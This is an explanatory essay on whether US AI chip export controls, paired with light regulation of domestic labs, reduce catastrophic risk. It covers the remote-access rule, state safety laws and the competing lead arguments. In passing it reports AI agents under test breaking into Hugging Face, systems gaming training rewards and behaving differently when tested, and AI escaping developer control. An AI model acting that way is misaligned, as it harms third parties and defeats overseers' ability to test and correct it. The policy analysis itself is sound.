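# Whether denying rivals AI chips while regulating domestic labs lightly can reduce catastrophic risk

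## The two halves of US policy and the risks at stake

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and since November 2026 it has also restricted renting them to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. It regulates domestic AI developers far more lightly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other American frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need no federal licence to train or release a model.

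Some people defend combining chip controls with light domestic regulation as a way to avoid disaster. They think the worst danger is a foreign developer taking risks an American one would refuse, and they expect that keeping China behind will give the United States time to slow down later, when AI systems become more dangerous. Others reply that the most capable systems, which are also the most dangerous, are American, and that restricting China's access to chips does nothing to make them safer.

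Whether a country can lower catastrophic risk by denying AI chips to its rivals while regulating its own developers lightly depends partly on what each half of the policy contains, and both halves changed during 2026. Catastrophic risk means the chance that people use AI to cause mass casualties, that humans permanently lose control of AI, or that another disaster of similar scale occurs.

### Why a government can control compute

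Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers also need algorithms, data and skilled people, but these are hard to keep inside a border. An algorithm, for example, can leave the country in a published paper or with an engineer who knows it. Chips are easier to control because very few factories can make ones that are good enough.

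ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that only a few manufacturers can make AI chips, and that the chips depend on specialised memory, which is also scarce. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to build. A government with leverage over a handful of companies in friendly countries therefore has leverage over nearly the whole supply.

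The number of chips needed to train a frontier model also helps export controls work. Developers use tens or hundreds of thousands at a time, in buildings with the power demand of a town. Building at this scale is expensive. The International Energy Agency, as ABC News reports, put capital spending by five large technology companies above $400 billion in 2025 and expected a further 75% rise in 2026. Controls can therefore matter even if some chips get through, since a rival may still have far fewer than it wants.

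The legal tool is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before certain foreign users can receive a good or access to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system. BIS can presume that it will refuse licence applications or weigh each one on its merits, and how strict a control is in practice depends a good deal on that choice.

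### What China may not buy

US policies on chip exports and domestic AI labs have moved in different directions since 2022, with some reversals. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for advanced chips bound for China. In 2023 it expanded those controls and, that October, ordered American developers to report their largest training runs to the government. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for chips. President Trump revoked the reporting order on his first day, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. For eighteen months, nobody outside the government knew exactly what would replace the rule.

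The restriction on sales survived all this. A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and in practice the United States bans the sale of its best ones, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips of the older Nvidia H200 class. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that the licence requirement covers any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters had begun to doubt this after the Diffusion Rule was dropped, but on 31 May 2026 BIS issued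 guidance that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

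### The remote-access rule

All of these controls applied to chips changing hands or crossing borders, but a company can use a chip without owning it. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy an Nvidia server could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia without breaking any US rule.

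BIS moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it binds at once while the public can still comment. It took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (The rule's text speaks of "super intelligence" where earlier rules spoke of artificial intelligence. An executive order changed the government's vocabulary; the chips are the same.)

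Suppose an American supplier is about to ship chips to a data centre in Japan whose operator plans to rent computing power to a Chinese AI company. The supplier has to check where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is again the test, and how much computing power the data centre will provide to such customers. If the amount exceeds the threshold and the supplier knows what the chips are for, it needs a licence before it ships. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the rule contains no presumption of refusal.

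The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

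For the newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, the figure is closer to 330. These are small clusters. The low threshold fits the rule's stated aim, which covers both companies that train advanced models and companies that run them for customers.

The count applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, including over digital connections. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster across small buildings and wiring them together. Separate sites with no such link do not seem to be counted together. The firm advises industry to consider commenting on both the threshold and the counting method.

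Operators may also need a licence after the chips have arrived. If the Japanese operator first serves only Japanese customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a licence. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, are exempt.

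The rule also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a raised risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in the countries under a licence requirement now have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls. BIS also formally removed most of the old Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS never enforced that control, but removing it makes it clearer that the policy relies on controlling chips.

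The restrictions still depend on the transfer or change in use of a chip, so they are not a general ban on Chinese use of American computing. Wiley's lawyers think BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services without giving it up. The rule is directed at overseas data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that four days before BIS released the rule, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well.

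Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend the export-control statute to cover remote access. Senate proposals listed by ABC News would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track where chips go, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

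### What binds an American developer

No federal statute requires a developer to obtain a licence, pass a safety test or notify an official before it trains or releases a general-purpose model. The federal government offers voluntary testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before release. CAISI has no power to block a model's release, even if it finds dangerous abilities.

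The binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

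New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. It shortens the reporting period for incidents to 72 hours and sets up an office to oversee developers. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

These laws have some force. In California, a company that ignores its published safety framework is now breaking the law, whereas a few years ago the framework would have been only a voluntary commitment. But the developer still writes the framework and decides how much risk is acceptable, and no official has to agree before it releases the model.

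The two halves of the policy treat scale differently. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days takes about 29,000 H100 chips, assuming they run at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. That is nearly forty times the roughly 760 chips at which an overseas data centre serving a Chinese company comes under a licence requirement. An American company that passes the operations threshold must provide documents to California but does not need anyone's permission.

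Washington could make domestic regulation stricter or lighter. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced AI systems unless they had joined a Department of Energy testing programme. An executive order of December 2025, by contrast, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calls for a single national framework to override many of them. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

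Regulators and courts can also act after something has gone wrong, as they did in the autumn of 2026. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 16 November, the day BIS released its chip rule, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the break-in foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) in *California sues OpenAI*.

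The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand, so advance duties and later legal action are not entirely separate. But lawsuits deter least when the potential harm is greatest, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and a court can do little about a system that humans have permanently lost control of. "Lightly regulated" therefore understates what American developers now face for ordinary harms, but it remains broadly accurate for catastrophic ones, provided it means that developers must disclose a fair amount and need nobody's approval.

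### Three routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. It could begin with an American company's system, even without a public release, since a company may run its strongest models internally for months with access to its own code and computers. It could also begin with a system from a Chinese or other foreign developer. The mechanism may be identical in both cases, but they need separate treatment because American law can bind the American company directly, while chip denial affects only the foreign one.

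The remaining route to catastrophe is misuse by anyone, where the AI does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm, perhaps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The user may be from a different country than the one where the model was built. An American criminal can download a Chinese model whose weights are public, and a foreign government can steal an American model.

Chip denial affects these routes mostly through the lead, which is how long ago the leading country's best models could do what the follower's best models can do now. If the best Chinese model in December can do what the best American model could do in May, the lead is seven months. The senators who wrote to the Commerce Department cited estimates of six to nine months. The follower would not necessarily need the same number of months to catch up if the leader stopped.

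Arguments over the policy often confuse whether it is meant to reduce catastrophic risk with whether it does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies its rule on national security grounds. The accompanying announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions. The rule itself mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, all things a hostile government might do on purpose. Several of these dangers are forms of misuse, but the list does not include an AI system escaping its own developer.

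That is some evidence of motive but very little evidence of effect. A government that cared only about winning a commercial race might still make everyone safer by delaying a reckless foreign laboratory, while a government sincerely worried about extinction might provoke its rival into cutting corners. Motive matters for a narrower reason, which is that the safety case for a lead depends on somebody eventually giving up part of it in exchange for caution, and a government that wants the lead for its own sake has less reason to do so.

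## The case for restraining rivals first

Supporters of chip controls and light domestic regulation rarely set out their whole argument in one place. At full strength it consists of four claims:

1. A rival country's developers would be more dangerous than American ones, either because they take less care over safety or because their government would use AI to attack and repress people.
2. Denying those developers advanced chips makes the American lead longer.
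3. A longer lead relieves American developers of the pressure to cut corners, and gives them or their government time to spend on safety later.
4. Binding safety rules at home would use up that lead if they came now.

The case for chip controls alone rests on fewer assumptions than the case for pairing them with light domestic regulation. The controls have to slow Chinese developers down, and then one further reason is enough to justify them. If Chinese developers are more dangerous than American ones, slowing them delays that danger, whatever the Americans do in the meantime. If the two are equally careful, a longer American lead still helps, as long as it makes the Americans more careful than they would otherwise be.

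*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter essay, makes an even sparser case. It argues that existential risk grows as more groups acquire powerful AI, and that chip controls keep the number of groups down. It acknowledges that this doesn't settle which groups should have powerful AI, and that Chinese researchers are unlikely to agree that it should be the Americans.

Light regulation at home takes more to justify than denying rivals chips. Rules would have to shorten the American lead, and that lead would have to be worth keeping, either because the rival is dangerous or because Americans will use the time well. The lost time would also have to do more harm than the rules would prevent. Proof that regulation slows American companies would not be enough, since a rule that shortens the lead by a month could still do more good than harm.

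The argument is also in tension with itself, because its defenders want Americans to use some of their lead for safety work eventually, yet object to domestic rules for using up the lead in this way. They can answer that timing matters. A month of testing probably achieves more when researchers have the dangerous system in front of them than when they are guessing what it will be like. A government with a seven-month lead would be unwise to spend three of those months on models that turn out to be harmless. This is a good answer if somebody can recognise the right moment and has the power to act on it, and if the months saved earlier are still available then.

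### Earlier versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the OpenAI team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, popularized the argument for keeping a lead in his long June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. A course reading list from Aalborg University gives one of its headings as "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". According to a summary that chanamessinger posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks a close race to superintelligence would almost certainly end badly. He wants the United States to use its lead as a margin of safety and to negotiate from strength. He also thinks the government will have to take at least partial control of the work, which would go far beyond light regulation.

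Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something close to this combination. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he suggested that a coalition of democracies keep advanced chips from their adversaries and use the resulting advantage to bargain. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and capable models a few months later, he wrote that they made export controls "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk). In *The urgency of interpretability*, Amodei (2025) called for both light-touch transparency rules and chip controls. He said the controls would create a "security buffer", giving researchers time to learn how AI models work inside before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

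In a June 2026 essay, Amodei made clear that he had settled for light rules because he could not get more. He wrote that safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip controls because these kept options open and prepared for a fast response, at a time when few policymakers would consider anything stronger. He added that such measures "are not enough".

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

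Anthropic published the fullest recent version of the lead argument in May 2026, as *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and expected AI to transform the economy and the military balance by 2028. It argued that Chinese developers have the talent to keep up but not the compute, and that they stay close by getting American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres and by distilling American models (training their own models on the stronger models' answers). Anthropic thought the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both the chip access and the distillation.

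The lead is supposed to grow because developers with more chips can run more experiments as well as train bigger models, and those experiments help them find ways to get better results from each chip. The advantage compounds as AI systems take over more of that research. Distillation also needs a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls should make it harder for rivals to copy their models.

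In one scenario, the United States tightens its controls, and Chinese developers cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to write rules for the technology. In the other, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world.

The 12-to-24-month figure is a forecast that depends on good enforcement. Anthropic cites a wide and growing gap in computing power but does not show how that gap converts into months. Some of what it asked for has since happened. In May it complained that export law did not apply to Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and the November rule now covers a good part of that business.

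Anthropic argues that a comfortable American lead would improve safety by easing neck-and-neck competition. When Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release products quickly and skip careful testing, and governments hesitate to require the testing because they are afraid of falling behind.

The claim about companies is plausible but incomplete, since American developers also race each other. Even with a two-year lead over China, OpenAI could be only a few weeks ahead of or behind Anthropic, which would give both companies other reasons to hurry.

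Anthropic's argument about governments was tested within a week, when President Trump called off an executive order on vetting powerful AI models on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). This can be read as support for Anthropic's point that a short lead makes a government afraid to regulate. But Trump's stated reason was that the US was ahead, and he could give the same reason with a two-year lead. Anthropic does not say how long a lead would have to be before a government felt able to give up some of it by regulating.

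Anthropic also supports talks with China on AI safety. It claims they go best when the United States has a large advantage to bargain with, and so treats denying China chips as a way to improve them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* also favours combining controls with talks, though it concedes that controls hamper engagement somewhat. It argues that different organisations handle the two jobs, so a Chinese laboratory may talk to an independent research group even while it resents the Commerce Department. The essay compares this to nuclear weapons, where it says preventing their spread while cooperating on safety is better than doing either alone. Neither source offers a case in which a longer AI lead produced a better agreement.

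Much of the paper concerns deliberate harm by the Chinese government. Anthropic describes automated surveillance, drone swarms and hacking. It also considers what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build something like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The Chinese Communist Party would then have been the first to use it. For anyone who fears that government more than the American one, this is a strong reason to want an American lead, but it concerns misuse. The risk that a developer loses control of its own system comes up in the argument about haste and in the comparisons Anthropic cites between the safety practices of Chinese and American companies.

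The paper ends with three requests: close the loopholes in chip controls, stop distillation, and promote exports of American AI. Anthropic would profit from all three, since it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. None of the requests is for lighter regulation at home, and the argument about haste only makes sense if government safety rules are worth having.

### What Anthropic wants at home

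Less than a month later, in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for much stricter domestic rules. It wrote that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that government should have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations.

The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on research. In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that these developers publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own risk assessment. If it found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards,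 or if the developer had not allowed a proper evaluation, a federal agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also proposes that Congress leave state laws alone unless it passes a law at least as strong.

Anthropic's framework would let policymakers start with a lighter version of the blocking power and revisit it as models improve and more evaluators become available. It also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court before it can act.

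Anthropic's lobbying has been harder to reconcile with its June proposals. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and arguably worse than existing law at stopping the release of a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those thresholds match California's definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic had recommended in June, so they don't weaken its earlier position. Safety advocates still objected strongly to the draft,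 and the company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Hashim suspects that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. Even if he is right, that would not mean the company believes that domestic rules give China the lead.

### Who thinks rules would cost the lead

The Trump administration believes in regulating domestic labs lightly, and has written that view into two executive orders. The December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and states with onerous AI laws could lose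 some broadband funding.

The order's evidence has little to do with catastrophic risk. It says companies must comply with fifty different sets of rules, and its example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says could force models to produce false results. Even if that law were as harmful as the order suggests, it would not follow that testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is very burdensome.

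On 2 June Trump signed the second order, a version of one he had refused to sign in May. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, opens by crediting the American lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It tells officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under a separate clause, nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

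David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises Trump on technology, has made the argument most explicitly. A week after the June order, he warned that the US could lose the AI race if it created "an FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves new drugs. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China, so really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

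The Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard drug review in about ten months, after years of trials. By his estimate, an AI agency that took ten months would delay American releases by more than the American lead, which is a serious objection to that kind of regulator.

A shorter review would do much less damage. If Congress made the 30-day period in the June order compulsory, and companies kept training their next models while the government tested the current ones, each release would come a month later. Measured by released models, a lead of six to nine months would fall to five to eight and stay there, because the delay does not add up from one model to the next. A rule that slowed research itself by a tenth, however, would shorten the lead by about 1.2 months every year, and a six-month lead would be gone in five years. Sacks's warning that every month counts applies much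 better to rules of that sort, so whether regulation uses up the lead depends heavily on what it requires.

In July, Sacks gained apparent support for his view when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in blind tests of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote of American data-centre bans and proposals for government approval of new models, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The release is good evidence that the American lead was short, but it provides little evidence of how much regulation would slow American developers, because China had caught up that far while Washington barely regulated them.

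Sacks has made the same argument against state laws. In January he worried that 1,200 different state laws could make the United States lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing that a patchwork of state rules would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot", according to his testimony for *AI at a Crossroads*. He said more than 1,000 AI-related bills were then pending around the country, but most bills never become law, and those that do cover many subjects besides catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied for months before the December order, and warned that state laws could hurt American competitiveness with China, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

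On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would help with the risks (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He said there could be guardrails but named none. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", as long as the country kept its edge over China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Trump and his allies regarded the leading laboratories' fears as overblown or self-serving. Later that month Trump said he would leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's.

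A few supporters back the policy without claiming that it is safe. In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) argues that Americans no longer share the morality that regulation would need. He thinks the realistic course is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small".

Not all conservatives accept that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues instead that China will win if people do not trust American AI enough to use it, and that Congress should set federal standards before it overrides state ones. This argument concerns adoption more than how fast labs improve their models, but Anthropic thinks adoption is one of the areas in which the two countries are competing.

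The two halves of American policy, chip denial and light domestic regulation, have different supporters. Anthropic wants strict chip denial and, at least officially, strong domestic rules. Sacks wants light domestic rules, but he calls his programme "pro-export", and in 2025 he defended selling China a weakened Nvidia chip to keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market. The administration has adopted both halves, but neither executive order presents them as a single plan to prevent catastrophe.

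### Which mistakes can be undone

Another argument for combining chip controls with light domestic regulation is that the harm from failing to restrict chips could be permanent. If a Chinese developer lost control of a powerful system, or the Chinese government used one to dominate other countries, it would be too late to impose the chip controls that would have prevented it. Since Congress can pass a missing domestic law next year, it is sensible to impose chip controls now and wait for better information before regulating domestic labs more heavily. Sacks's position is somewhat similar. He sees very little evidence of imminent catastrophe, but told Fox Business that "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it".

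One reply is that a catastrophe caused by a domestic lab would also be permanent. An AI system that had escaped human control would be no easier to recapture if an American company had built it, and a law passed afterwards would come too late.

Once both catastrophes are permanent, irreversibility no longer favours either policy. Suppose a domestic rule lowers the chance of an American catastrophe by *d*, while the lead it uses up raises the chance of a Chinese one by *f*. If each would cause the same loss *L*, the rule is worth having when

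*d* × *L* > *f* × *L*, that is, when *d* > *f*

If a catastrophe would be equally bad whether it came from American or Chinese AI, its size and permanence don't affect whether a domestic rule is worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule cut the American risk from 5% to 4% and raised the Chinese risk from 3% to 3.5%. The rule would be worth having however terrible the catastrophe, because it would lower the total risk. A defender can answer that the losses are unequal, because lasting domination by a dictatorship would be worse than the domestic disasters that rules might prevent. That answer is reasonable for some forms of misuse, but it is much harder to maintain for human extinction or the permanent loss of control over AI.

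Leaving rules until later also depends on a warning arriving before the disaster and the government acting on it in time. Garekar thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Some of what a later law would need takes years to build. Anthropic notes in its June framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and that defences such as disease surveillance and stockpiles "cannot be stood up in a crisis". Someone who wants to keep the option of strict rules therefore has reason to fund evaluators and defences now, even if they oppose the rules for now.

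Overriding state laws is harder to defend on these grounds. It prevents state legislatures, which could act quickly, from adding rules, and leaves the decision to a Congress that has not yet passed any.

Chip denial may not be fully reversible either. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the value of the controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it is two or three years away, a chip shortage could hold China back when it matters most. If it is a decade or more away, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, sooner than it would have without the controls, and lifting them would not undo that. Anthropic's date of 2028 is well within the shorter period, so anyone who accepts it has reason to think the controls will have their intended effect before China can replace the withheld chips.

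## The case that the main danger is at home

Chip controls act on foreign companies, but the most capable AI systems are American. Critics of the current policy therefore think it neglects the larger danger. A model needs to be able to find software vulnerabilities before it can escape from a company's network by exploiting them, and it needs to know a good deal of biology to be much help with a biological weapon. If danger depends on ability in this way, each new danger should appear first in the country with the best models.

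Anthropic's own example, Claude Mythos Preview, fits this argument because an American company built it. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, is also American.

Suppose American AI developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. For seven months after a dangerous ability first appears, every system that has it is American, barring theft, and denying chips to China does nothing about those systems. Chinese developers then catch up and create a second danger, which chip controls can delay, but by then American companies have probably moved on to something more powerful. The controls therefore act on the less capable part of the world's AI, while Congress barely regulates the more capable part, which it could regulate directly.

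The leader also has to handle each new ability without anyone else's experience to guide it. A follower can learn from the leader's accidents, and by the time its own model can attack banks or power companies, these targets may have fixed the weaknesses that the first such model found.

How dangerous a system is depends on its safeguards and how many people can use it, as well as its ability. A year-old Chinese model that anyone can download and alter might do more harm in criminal hands than a better American model that refuses dangerous requests. The argument is more convincing for loss of control, which depends heavily on whether an AI system can outwit the people overseeing it. Even then, a careless developer with a slightly weaker model could be more likely to lose control than a careful one with the best model, so the argument gives a reason to presume that the main danger is American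 but doesn't prove it.

### Alignment is a problem for any winner

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why a country does not solve this problem by being the first to build superintelligence. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently after deployment. Tests do not settle whether it will, because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

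These difficulties come from the training methods, so they would affect an American company as much as a Chinese one. It is much less clear how likely they are to end in disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review, according to which it is hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey the same year, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

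A defender of the American lead can accept all of this and reply that American companies will be more careful than their rivals. That may be true, but then it is their care that reduces the risk, and the lead helps only if it makes them more likely to be careful.

### Less time for safety research

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), makes the most systematic argument against trying to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The philosophers count a country as racing to AGI if the main aim of its AI policy is to get there first. The two halves of American policy match the priorities they say racing gives a country: to avoid rules that would slow its own developers, and to slow its competitors.

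For most of the paper, they accept their opponents' premises that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for a country that cared only about itself.

One reason is that alignment would prevent only some of the possible catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. Someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power. A country that feared losing might start a war to stop its rival. People might also hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until nobody could take them back. Laws and treaties could reduce these risks, but legislatures and diplomats work slowly, and faster AI progress gives them less time.

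Racing also makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the abilities it has built stay within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the developer is about to leave that range, but this helps little if competition keeps it from stopping.

Then there is the time available. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of ability before better ones replace them. The amount of safety work done at each level is roughly

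safety work per level = pace of safety research × time spent at that level

so safety research would have to go twice as fast just to stay even. Racing makes this harder, because companies have a reason to put both their staff and their AI systems to work on capabilities instead.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that safety research does not speed up by itself. Supporters of racing say that better models are better objects of study and can also do some of the research. If AI doubled the pace of both safety research and AI progress, the effects would cancel out. That seems optimistic, because AI systems help most where somebody can check the answer, and it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a model is honest. But this is an empirical question, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer it only by assuming that other things are equal.

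Their claim that competition makes companies less willing to stop is better supported. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the quotation, the executive does not specify whether the competitors are Chinese or American. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and a domestic rule that bound all of them would remove the pressure they create, which chip controls cannot do.

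### What is first place worth?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the AI race would bring dominance. A country with very advanced AI could perhaps dominate one with today's AI, but its rival would probably be only slightly behind. They suggest that, on an imagined scale of AI ability, dominance might require reaching level 30 while the rival was still at level 15. Such a lead would be hard to keep. People generally rate AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security against theft, which would not stop a determined government from stealing a model. A country about to lose might also sabotage or bomb the winner's data centres.

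AI that rapidly improved itself could open a much larger gap, but it would also be harder to control. A government that lost control of such a system could not use it to dominate anyone.

If a small lead does not bring dominance, an American government has less to fear from being slightly behind, which weakens the case for chip controls too.

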